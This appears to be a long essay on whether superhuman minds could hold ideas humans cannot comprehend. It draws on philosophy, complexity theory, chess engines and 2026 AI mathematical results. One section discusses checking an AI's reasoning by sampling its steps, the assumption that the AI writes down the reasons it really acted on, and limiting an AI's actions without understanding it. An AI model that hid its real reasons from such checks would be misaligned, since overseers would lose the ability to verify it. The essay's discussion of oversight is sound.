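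The principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, it concerns how complicated a system's behaviour is, not what the system can achieve. A storm can't prove or explain a theorem. A standard that ranks storms and mathematicians as equals leaves out most of what people mean by understanding, so it can't settle whether some minds understand more than others.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram (2025) writes that brains do something much narrower than computation in general. They reduce large amounts of sensory data to a few decisions by finding regularities that let them predict what will happen without simulating every step. He thinks of concepts as such regularities. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a much bigger brain might use millions. It could probably simplify its thoughts for us, as we would for a five-year-old, but we might not grasp many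 of its abstractions. He compares us to a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

His experience of designing a programming language suggests that education can close at least part of this gap. Once he understood them, most highly abstract ideas turned out to need familiar patterns of thought, and programmers now learn ideas that seemed abstruse decades ago. But people usually have to get used to one level of abstraction before the next. He also thinks that some discoveries depend on analogies between distant fields, and that no human brain can hold enough knowledge to find them all. A notation called combinators, which builds even addition out of a few abstract symbols, is so hard to read that he suspects it is beyond every brain-like system, including ones much bigger than ours.

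### Superior without a single scale

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017). A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw and hit, among other things. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so every one of them is better at playing centre field, however much running matters compared with throwing.

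In general, one mind dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Suppose three minds have these scores for memory and language:

| Mind | Memory | Language | Total | Total if language counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 17 | 25 |

Whether A is smarter than B depends on how much we think language matters. C is smarter than both as long as each ability counts for something. So Kelly may be right that intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

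One of Felten's readers objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but have no such list for intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight all possible goals and environments. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas, subhuman ones in others, and brilliant insights alongside mistakes few people would make. They think a machine is unlikely to outdo us at virtually every intellectual task while its design remains so different from ours.

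Dominance does become unlikely when there are many independent abilities. A mind with a 99% chance of beating us at each of 1,000 such abilities would have only about one chance in 23,000 of beating us at all of them. But abilities tend to be correlated, at least among AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 tests rank the models that took them. The median correlation between tests is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, and it is 0.68 for tests in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores.

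These figures compare AI models only with one another. Developers build most models in similar ways and want them to do well on similar tests, so we can learn little from the figures about whether a machine would be better than people at everything. Pinker makes a related point about IQ. He accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but compares this to the way cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems. He thinks we can't learn from this correlation what a mind far outside the human range would be like.

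Superiority also doesn't require strict dominance. People don't dominate bats or, if Kelly is right about the acorns, squirrels. If a machine had to beat us at everything to count as smarter, we wouldn't count as smarter than squirrels. But a person can draw a map of where the acorns are, while a squirrel has no comparable way to make up for not knowing algebra. This one-sided ability to make up for weaknesses is a better sign of superiority than winning every test.

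A mind can be incomprehensible to us in some respect without being superior overall, as with McGinn's bats. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one "using quantum computing whose logic is not understandable to us".

Image-recognition programs are a small-scale example of how strange machine vision can be. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people didn't notice but that caused a program to misclassify them, for example by identifying a dog as a cat. They labelled the altered pictures with these wrong categories and trained a new program on them alone. The new program correctly recognised many ordinary photographs, so the changes must have contained real clues, for example to what cats look like, that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that such programs aren't just making stupid mistakes. Researchers can still find and measure these clues,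 so people can comprehend them even though they can't see them.

We can't use dominance to measure how far one mind is above another, though. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The two steps are equal on the Elo scale, but they aren't necessarily equal gains in mathematical ability. This is a problem for anyone who tries to measure how far a mind is above us, as Bostrom did with chimpanzees and Aaronson with von Neumann. The idea of a difference in kind is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

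### Whether differences of degree are enough

When people debated the universal-learner view online in 2022, several thought it hardly mattered who was right. They argued that a mind that merely worked faster, remembered more and made fewer mistakes than we do could defeat us as surely as a mind superior in kind.

A lower error rate has a large effect on long plans. Someone with a 5% chance of error at each step has about a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If the chance of error is 0.000001%, there is a 99% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. The debaters added that a mind that was expert in every science could notice connections that no human specialist would, and that being first to solve a problem can bring lasting advantages, such as a patent.

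One of them gave the example of a medieval lord facing an opponent who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord doesn't understand what is happening, although the gap in technology isn't very large. Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur, and he could learn the recipe in an afternoon. He can comprehend it in principle and in practice, but this won't help him if he first meets it in battle.

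This example shows that being able to understand something is no protection if you don't understand it in time, but it doesn't show that every such lead is decisive. European armies had cannon by the 1320s, but early cannon were poor, and strong castles remained hard to take for about another century. Pinker's points about exponential searches and slow experiments are also reasons to doubt that speed alone would give a machine an overwhelming advantage. How dangerous a difference of degree would be depends on how much the extra speed and memory can achieve, and we can't settle that with the argument about differences in kind.

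Aaronson asked Pinker what would happen when machines can do everything important much better than we can. Aaronson thinks we can treat aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because we can still do so many things that they can't. His question doesn't depend on whether we can understand the machines' thoughts.

Some people think the distinction matters because it affects how we respond. We may decide that nothing can be done if we believe we face an incomprehensible mind, but if we face a mind like ours with better equipment, we can study its likely mistakes in people and in weaker machines. Pinker thinks that treating intelligence as a mechanism also draws attention to more concrete dangers, such as unemployment and systems that sort people unfairly. But the effect of a belief on people's morale isn't evidence about what kinds of mind are possible, and being able to understand a well-equipped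 mind's mistakes wouldn't help much if it acted too quickly for anyone to intervene.

### Checking, slowing down and catching up

The answer would make a difference to anyone who has to check an AI's reasons. Suppose an AI writes out its reasoning a thousand times faster than a person can check it. If the gap is only one of speed, a thousand people could keep up, and ten could check a random 1% of the steps. That sample would have only a 1% chance of including any particular bad step, but if there were a hundred bad steps, it would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. This works only if each step makes sense on its own and the AI has written down the reasons it really acted on.

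If the difference is one of kind, hiring more people won't help. People might still be able to trust a proof they don't understand, because a computer can check it, but there is no such checker for most advice and plans. For those, they would have to rely on the AI's past results or on simplified explanations like those Wolfram imagines. A simplified explanation may be useful for learning, but it could leave out the step that is wrong.

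For someone who needs to make a decision this year, an explanation that would take a century to follow is no more useful than one that nobody could ever follow. Whether some ideas are incomprehensible in principle matters more to people deciding which research to fund. If every idea is comprehensible in principle, better teaching and better tools for explanation might eventually let people follow that explanation in a week. If some ideas aren't, part of this effort will fail however well it is done, and it would be wise to also develop ways to limit what an AI can do without having to understand it.

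If people can't follow an AI only because it thinks too fast, slowing it down would help, because they could stop after each step and ask questions. They might not be willing to do this often, since they would give up much of the benefit of having a fast machine. But if the gap is one of kind, slowing the AI down wouldn't restore understanding, just as reading a proof aloud slowly wouldn't help a chimpanzee understand it.

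A gap in working memory falls between these cases. A pause gives people time to write things down, which might be enough to follow an argument they can take in pieces. It would help less with an idea whose parts make sense only when someone holds them all in mind at once.

In theory, enhancing humans could make up for differences in speed and memory. Some defenders of the universal-learner view expect that a human mind running on a computer with enough speed and memory would match a superintelligence. Aaronson's simulated Einstein is nearly an example. In practice, anyone who could build such hardware for people could presumably use it to improve machines too, so enhanced humans might understand the machines' ideas but still not keep up with the machines.

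If the machines are superior in kind, more memory won't be enough, and people would have to change how their brains form concepts. Deutsch thinks an artificial device could supply any part we lack. If he is right, people could close this gap too, but those who did might have thoughts that everyone else couldn't follow.

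## Whether working through a computation amounts to understanding it

If a superior mind is a computer of any ordinary kind, a person could carry out its thinking on paper, step by step, without any addition to the brain. Egan's notebook and Aaronson's slow motion both depend on this. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the person would understand the thoughts he was working through.

### The Chinese room

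The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he follows the rules, matching symbols by shape, to work out which ones to hand back. To the people outside, the symbols they pass in are questions about a story, and the ones he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. They also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those well too, but he understands only the English ones.

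Searle argued that he could run a program for Chinese himself without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that no computer understands anything just by running a program. Egan's critics need only the first claim. If it is true, a person might also run a program for alien physics without learning the physics.

According to the systems reply, a common answer to Searle, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an answer from the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block, who think that two minds would then share one head,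 one knowing only English and the other only Chinese.

These replies are reasonable defences of the idea that a computer can think, but they weaken the claim that people can understand whatever a computer can. Both concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese. If the man, the rules and the paper together understand alien physics, the man himself still doesn't. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks.

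A few philosophers reject the premise that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Larry Hauser thinks he might understand it without being aware that he does. But someone who understood alien physics in this way, and couldn't use or explain it, would not have gained what Egan promised.

Egan has a better defence, which is that the man could try to work out what the rules mean. The philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would probably learn before long what the symbols meant. Similarly, someone running a superior mind by hand would have a record of every step. He could look for patterns, change a symbol to see what happened, and test his guesses. This might well work, but he would be learning by studying the program, and universality guarantees only that he can run it. A complete record is often not enough for understanding. In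 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons, and decades later they were still trying to explain how it produces the worm's behaviour.

### A rule for moving points

Someone who has never managed to learn linear algebra could probably learn to follow the 28 entries in Minsky's table. With enough paper, that person could run any program, including one that solves linear algebra problems, without knowing what the problems were about.

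A small example from linear algebra shows what he would be missing. Suppose a rule replaces any pair of numbers (a, b) with (−b, a). Starting from (3, 1), it gives (−1, 3), then (−3, −1), then (1, −3), then (3, 1) again. Someone who wants the result of applying the rule 1,000,003 times could carry out every step. But someone who thinks of each pair as a point on a plane can see that the rule rotates the point a quarter turn around (0, 0). Four turns bring it back to where it started, so 1,000,003 turns have the same effect as three, and the answer is (1, −3).

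Both methods give the right answer. The person who sees the quarter turn can also answer questions that someone working through the steps can't, such as what happens if the rule is applied to a whole drawing. Someone working through the steps might notice after the fourth that the pairs had begun to repeat, but he would have to stop and think about what he was doing.

### Thirty-two million years for one second

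Suppose a superior mind performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person with a pencil performs one. The person would need 10<sup>15</sup> seconds, or about 32 million years, to work through one second of the mind's thinking. An hour of its thinking would take about 114 billion years, roughly eight times the age of the universe. If the person wrote one character per step, with 3,000 characters to a sheet, the paper for the first second would make a stack about 33,000 kilometres high.

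If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would work through one second of thought in about 35 hours and one hour of thought in about 14 years. But probably none of them would understand the thought. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

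Some philosophers think slowness itself rules out intelligence. Daniel Dennett argued that a creature that can't work out what matters around it in time to fend for itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason to side with him. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

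The calculation does show that hand simulation is very different from Aaronson's slow motion, which would only slow a fast mind's thoughts to about our speed. Someone simulating a mind by hand sees one operation at a time. A two-hour high-definition film contains about 360 billion pixels, counting every frame. A person who looked at one pixel a second would take more than 11,000 years to see them all, and wouldn't learn the plot unless he put the pixels together into pictures. Someone simulating a mind would likewise have to group its operations into something he recognised in order to follow its thoughts, and nobody knows whether he could always do that.

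### Knowing and the cost of answering

The 32 million years may be relevant to what the person understands, rather than just a practical detail. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives reasons to think that how much computation it takes to find an answer may be part of what it means to know it. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger.

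One of Aaronson's examples is the largest prime known in 2011, which was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. Someone might claim to beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1". That phrase describes exactly one prime, and a simple program would eventually print its digits. Yet hardly anyone would say we know this prime. His explanation is that we have a fast method for computing the digits from the first description, but no method that we can prove is fast for the second.

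Aaronson takes another example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly check that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but can't quickly find the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers contain the same information. Aaronson suggests looking at whole families of questions. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, while factoring an n-digit number by trying every possible divisor can take about 10<sup>n/2</sup>.

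| Digits | Steps to multiply | Steps to factor by trying divisors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10<sup>50</sup> |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10<sup>500</sup> |

Even the fastest method of factoring known when Aaronson wrote was hopelessly slow for large numbers. In his view, someone who knows how to multiply has a method that can answer any multiplication problem in a reasonable time, and people have no such method for factoring. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge likewise means being able to answer a huge range of questions in a reasonable time.

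This account explains what the person who sees the quarter turn has gained. To apply the rule n times, the other person needs n steps, while she needs only the last two digits of n. The account is less clear about someone simulating a mind by hand. He takes 10<sup>15</sup> times as long as the mind does on any question, large or small, so the time he needs grows at the same rate as the mind's. If we judge by growth alone, he knows everything the mind knows. Aaronson admits a similar difficulty with chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board would take perhaps 10<sup>60</sup> steps, but this number is fixed, so a theory about how the number of steps grows can't explain why we don't know how to play perfectly.

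Aaronson adds a condition that does exclude the man in the Chinese room. To know the answer to a question, a person must have a fast method for questions of that type and recognise that the question is of that type. For example, anyone can tell at once that 432,150 isn't prime, but only if they notice that it ends in 0. The man in the room doesn't know that he is answering questions about a restaurant. Aaronson doesn't claim that this is a full theory of knowledge, and says that complexity theory hasn't come close to providing one.

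Many of Searle's critics make a related point about programs. If a conversation can contain only a limited amount of information, a computer could in theory hold its side of any conversation by looking up each reply in a table, though the table would be far too big for the observable universe. The critics accept that such a table wouldn't understand anything, but they argue that a program small and fast enough to exist would have to contain abstract concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on whether efficiency makes a program conscious. Even if the critics are right, the concepts would be in the program, and the man could follow it without acquiring them.

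### Chunks and notation

People can't hold 10<sup>15</sup> operations in mind, or even ten, but they understand many things with far more than ten parts. They do this partly by chunking, or treating several items as one. The digits 106617891969 are hard to remember as twelve separate items but easy for someone who recognizes the dates of the Norman Conquest, the French Revolution and the first Moon landing.

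In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to three players for five seconds each. When the positions came from the middle of real games, a master put about 16 pieces back in the right place, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found that masters do have a small advantage with random positions. The master seems to have remembered familiar groups of pieces, and a random position contains hardly any.

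*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on experts in other fields and finds the same kind of skill. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and immediately knows which few signs to watch. A novice tries to reason about everything and often does badly, because he can't tell what matters. Practice produces this skill only where the signs reliably predict what will happen and people soon find out whether they were right. Political experts don't get much better at long-term forecasts, however long they practise.

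Notation lets people write several things as one symbol, much as chunking lets them remember several things as one unit. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations. About 20 years later, Oliver Heaviside condensed the core of it into four by using one symbol for a quantity with three components. A physicist can look at all four together and see how they fit. But the symbols are useful only to someone who already knows what they stand for, and a student may need years to learn the layers of concepts behind them.

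### Ideas with no short summary

A chunk is a kind of summary, so people can't chunk something that has no short summary. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a program of a few lines can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because any program that prints them would have to contain more or less the whole list.

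Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> programs that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a program. Nobody can reliably tell which strings these are, though. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound set of axioms, there is a limit beyond which the axioms can't be used to prove how complex a particular string is, even as a lower bound. If an alien theory looked like a million unrelated facts, we might never be able to rule out a short summary that we had missed.

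A list of coin tosses contains nothing to understand, so a superior mind could understand it no better than we can. An idea that another mind could grasp but we couldn't chunk would need many parts that fit together to explain something, with no shorter way to say it. A language's vocabulary is somewhat like this, because most words have no logical connection with their meanings. People still learn tens of thousands of words, but they need only a few at a time.

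Suppose instead that a theory has 10,000 parts and that its most important consequences depend on how certain parts interact. A person could write the theory down and even memorise it. There are about 50 million pairs of parts, so at ten seconds a pair, examining them all would take about 16 years without sleep. There are about 167 billion groups of three, and examining those at the same rate would take around 53,000 years. A mind that could hold all 10,000 parts at once might immediately see which group matters. It could then show us that group, and we could check it in ten seconds.

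We would be much worse off if the reason something is true involved all 10,000 parts at once. We could still verify that it was true, since each step of a proof needs only a few items, but we might never see why. More working memory would close this gap, so it isn't strictly a difference in kind. But extra paper, which is all Egan offers us, might not close it.

### Yampolskiy on minds with more states

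In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) argues more directly that some minds are beyond human comprehension. He points out that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and that other minds could have many more. If another mind has four states and ours has only three, we must use one of our states to represent two of its states, so we can't tell those two apart. He concludes that we could never fully understand such a mind.

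This does show that we can't keep a complete copy of a bigger mind in our heads, but understanding seldom requires one. A litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, which can be arranged in far more ways than the neurons in a brain can fire. A physicist can still explain why the air presses harder on its container when it gets hotter. A child who has learned to add can find the sum of any two numbers, although there are infinitely many pairs and she has memorised few of the answers.

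The argument would also prove too much. If understanding a mind required a separate state for each of its states, nobody could fully understand another person and have any room left for thoughts of their own. A superior mind couldn't fully understand another mind of its own size either. The argument also leaves out paper, which people can use to add as many states as they like.

Yampolskiy's definitions make his conclusion easier to reach. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a program uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts and their weights would be accurate but not very helpful, while naming only the two most important would be simple but not quite accurate. People usually accept the simpler explanation. If we also knew that those two facts alone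 would have led to the same decision for 97 applicants in 100, we would know how far to trust it.

He also argues from incompressibility that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the whole program and its data. Any decision can be written as a long number, and some numbers have no shorter description. But this doesn't show that good decisions are incompressible. Programs learn by finding regularities, just as firefighters do, and a shorter description can capture a regularity. It remains uncertain how much of a program's skill comes from a few large regularities and how much from millions of tiny ones.

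Yampolskiy's third argument is based on Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given system of axioms. He compares decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. The comparison fails because a program reaches every decision in a finite number of steps, and those steps are a complete record of how it did so.

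Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when the record is far too long to read. He gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, a full proof has to cover 3<sup>11</sup>, or about 177,000, variations. A good player might reduce most of them to one remark, such as that the king can never leave the corner. If no such remark exists, people would have to check the variations by computer and accept the result. Yampolskiy allows that humans and superintelligent machines may belong to the same class of computer if they have infinite time, so his claim is mainly about what people can comprehend in practice.

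### How much one idea can save

Sometimes the result of an enormous computation can be explained in one sentence. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle. There are 10<sup>11</sup> ways to put 11 pigeons into 10 holes, and in every one of them some hole has at least two pigeons. A person can see this without trying any, because there are more pigeons than holes. Many standard programs for solving logical puzzles can't use that reason. They try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Someone who carried out such a program by hand would become certain of the result without learning the reason for it.

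Gödel found in 1936 that a stronger set of axioms can shorten proofs by any amount. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a proof of length n from the stronger axioms, while its shortest proof from the weaker axioms is longer than f(n).

One example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols." If it had such a proof, it would be false, and checking the proof within arithmetic would show that the sentence was false. Arithmetic would then contradict itself. So if we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, we can prove the sentence in a page or so. Without that axiom, arithmetic can still prove it by going through every possible proof with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols and finding that none works. But since the sentence is true, that proof must itself have at least 10<sup>100</sup>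 symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published a less artificial example, an inference that takes a page or two in second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties as well as things. In standard first-order logic, the same inference needs more symbols than the number written as a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. This weakens the support that Gödel's earlier theorem gives Egan, because a person with only the basic rules of logic might need a proof too long to physically exist.

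A superior mind could therefore have an extra principle that made whole subjects easy. The principle might be only a line long, and the mind could tell it to us. Mathematicians already accept that arithmetic is consistent, and they use second-order logic without difficulty. If we couldn't see why some other principle was true, we could still adopt it on trust and follow every proof that used it. We would then have representational access to the subject without intuitive understanding. Nobody has yet found a principle that other minds can see to be true and humans can't.

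### Busy beaver numbers

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky looks to mathematics for evidence that there is no end to the insights a mind can have. The nth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before stopping, among those that do stop when started on a blank tape. No program can calculate these numbers for every n, because anyone who had them could run any such machine for the corresponding number of steps and know whether it would ever stop.

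The first four numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The sixth is greater than a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Yudkowsky suggests that each new record holder behaves in a new and interesting way, so the series contains endless deep insights that nobody could reduce to earlier ones. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive.

When he wrote that in 2008, people believed but had not proved that the fifth number was 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of them not academics, proved it using Coq, a proof checker like Lean. Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, had written in 1963 that even the fourth number seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and in 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of the fifth.

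The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Most of them didn't require a new insight, because general methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. Every attempt to classify one of the 13, Skelet #17, had failed until Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never stops. The Coq version of that proof is nearly 7,000 lines long.

Another of the 13, Skelet #1, runs for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a loop. At 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second, reaching the loop would take more than 10<sup>29</sup> years. The group proved that it loops for ever, although nobody could have followed it there step by step. Working through a computation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding what it does.

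Yudkowsky's argument supports the idea that there will always be new truths to find, but this doesn't mean any of them are closed to humans. Similarly, there are infinitely many whole numbers, but a patient enough person could count to any of them. No computer can calculate every busy beaver number, so that limit applies to a superior machine as well as to us.

Some busy beaver numbers are better candidates for truths we couldn't discover. Blanchard and colleagues report that the usual axioms of set theory can't determine the value of the 748th. Other researchers have claimed the same for the 432nd, and Aaronson guesses it may be true of the 20th. To prove one of these values, a mind would need stronger axioms and some reason to believe them. A superior mind might have better judgement about which axioms to trust. But people invent and study stronger axioms too, and no one has shown that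 they couldn't find the right ones.

With the 25th busy beaver number, we could find an answer without understanding it. Somebody has built a 25-state machine that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. If a superior mind told us the busy beaver number, and we had an unimaginable amount of time, we could run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, we would know that the conjecture was true, but we might have no idea why.

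## What people have been able to understand of machine discoveries

Machines have produced many correct answers that nobody can explain, and others that people soon understood. When a machine finds something people missed, they can test whether they can follow a different kind of thinker. Chess players have had such discoveries to study the longest.

### Endgame tables

Endgame tables give a perfect move for any chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. A program builds each table by working backwards. It lists every legal arrangement of a few pieces and marks the checkmates. Then it marks each position where a player can move straight to checkmate, then each where every move by the opponent allows that, and so on until it finds no more. The positions left over are draws. The tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, and one of the forced wins takes over 500 moves.

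The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some wins of more than 200 moves that the computer scientist Lewis Stiller had found in this way. Krabbé compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed to him, "but it's in Estonian". He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

People have learned to play some of the shorter chess endings. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table for queen against rook, an ending that textbooks called an easy win for the queen. He bet the American champion Walter Browne that Browne couldn't beat the table within 50 moves. Browne lost the bet, because the table's defences looked unnatural and his usual methods didn't work against them. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again and won on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have taken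 31. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn studied Thompson's tables and wrote several books of advice for human players.

The 500-move wins are poor evidence for minds beyond our comprehension, because the program that found them contains no explanation of the moves either. The shortest explanation may be a vast list of positions, in which case a superior mind would have nothing more to understand than we do. Or there may be an elegant principle that everyone has missed.

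### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, is a better test. It learned chess only by playing against itself, and it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It must have been much better at judging which moves were worth examining. Players learned a good deal just by watching its games, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan wrote a book explaining them, *Game Changer*.

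Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players didn't already have. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for weighted sums of these numbers that were high in the lines of play AlphaZero preferred and low in the lines it rejected. They treated each sum as a possible concept.

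They then discarded most of the candidate concepts. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players to see whether the concept was new.

Four top grandmasters took part in the last stage. Each tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The researchers gave them no explanation in words, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

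Schut and colleagues generalized too far when they concluded that the knowledge AlphaZero may have and humans lack is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The grandmasters saw only concepts that another program had already learned from examples, so the experiment couldn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. Only four players took part, and they may have improved partly by noticing what sort of move tended to be right in these puzzles.

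Another study of AlphaZero gives more support to the view that all reasoners share the same basic tools. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues searched its network for concepts that human players use, such as king safety and material balance. They found many of them, though AlphaZero was trained without any human games.

### Mathematical results from 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI models settled several problems on which mathematicians had been stuck for decades.

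| Result | Date | Who or what checked it | What people have explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | 20 July | Several mathematicians and two kinds of proof checker | Nearly everything, within about two days |
| Faster methods exist for 3SUM and shortest paths | 5 October | Two specialists, who wrote the paper | They simplified and strengthened the proof |
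| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Lean | Researchers posted simpler proofs within days |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | 26 October | A proof checker, then five outside experts | Enough for the experts to accept it in November |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Lean and several other checkers | The outline, but not the hardest part |

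The Jacobian result is the easiest to follow. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture, from 1939, was that if you can undo such a map near every point, you can undo the whole map. Alpöge put the question to the model Claude Fable 5 after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the model worked on it during the football World Cup final.

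The map it found fits on three lines. It passes the local test everywhere, but it can't be undone because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check the map by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified it with Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean, in an entry dated the day Alpöge announced the result.

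At first the map looked like an enormous coincidence. Three polynomials of degree seven, like the map's, have only 360 coefficients between them, but 1,329 quantities must all be zero for the map to pass the local test. Tao wrote in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

By the time he wrote, a day after the announcement, other people had already explained the map geometrically. His explanation starts from school algebra. You can split the polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. So you can't recover the pair of factors from the product alone. But if you already know roughly what the linear factor is, and its root isn't close to either root of the quadratic, there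 is only one way to split the product. You can therefore undo the multiplication locally but not globally, and the AI's map is a disguised form of this multiplication.

One step still puzzles Tao. To turn the multiplication into a counterexample, he has to restrict it to certain pairs of factors and show that these pairs correspond exactly to the points of ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three ways to make the restriction, and the correspondence holds for only one. He can confirm this by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, give a simpler account of which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they say its coefficients are still unexplained. Tao's construction produces the whole map, including the coefficients, apart from trivial changes of variable.

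### Simplified proofs and arguments over credit

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of n numbers, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could have an exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model found one with a lower exponent. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof in their October 2026 paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The paper lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM, and from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

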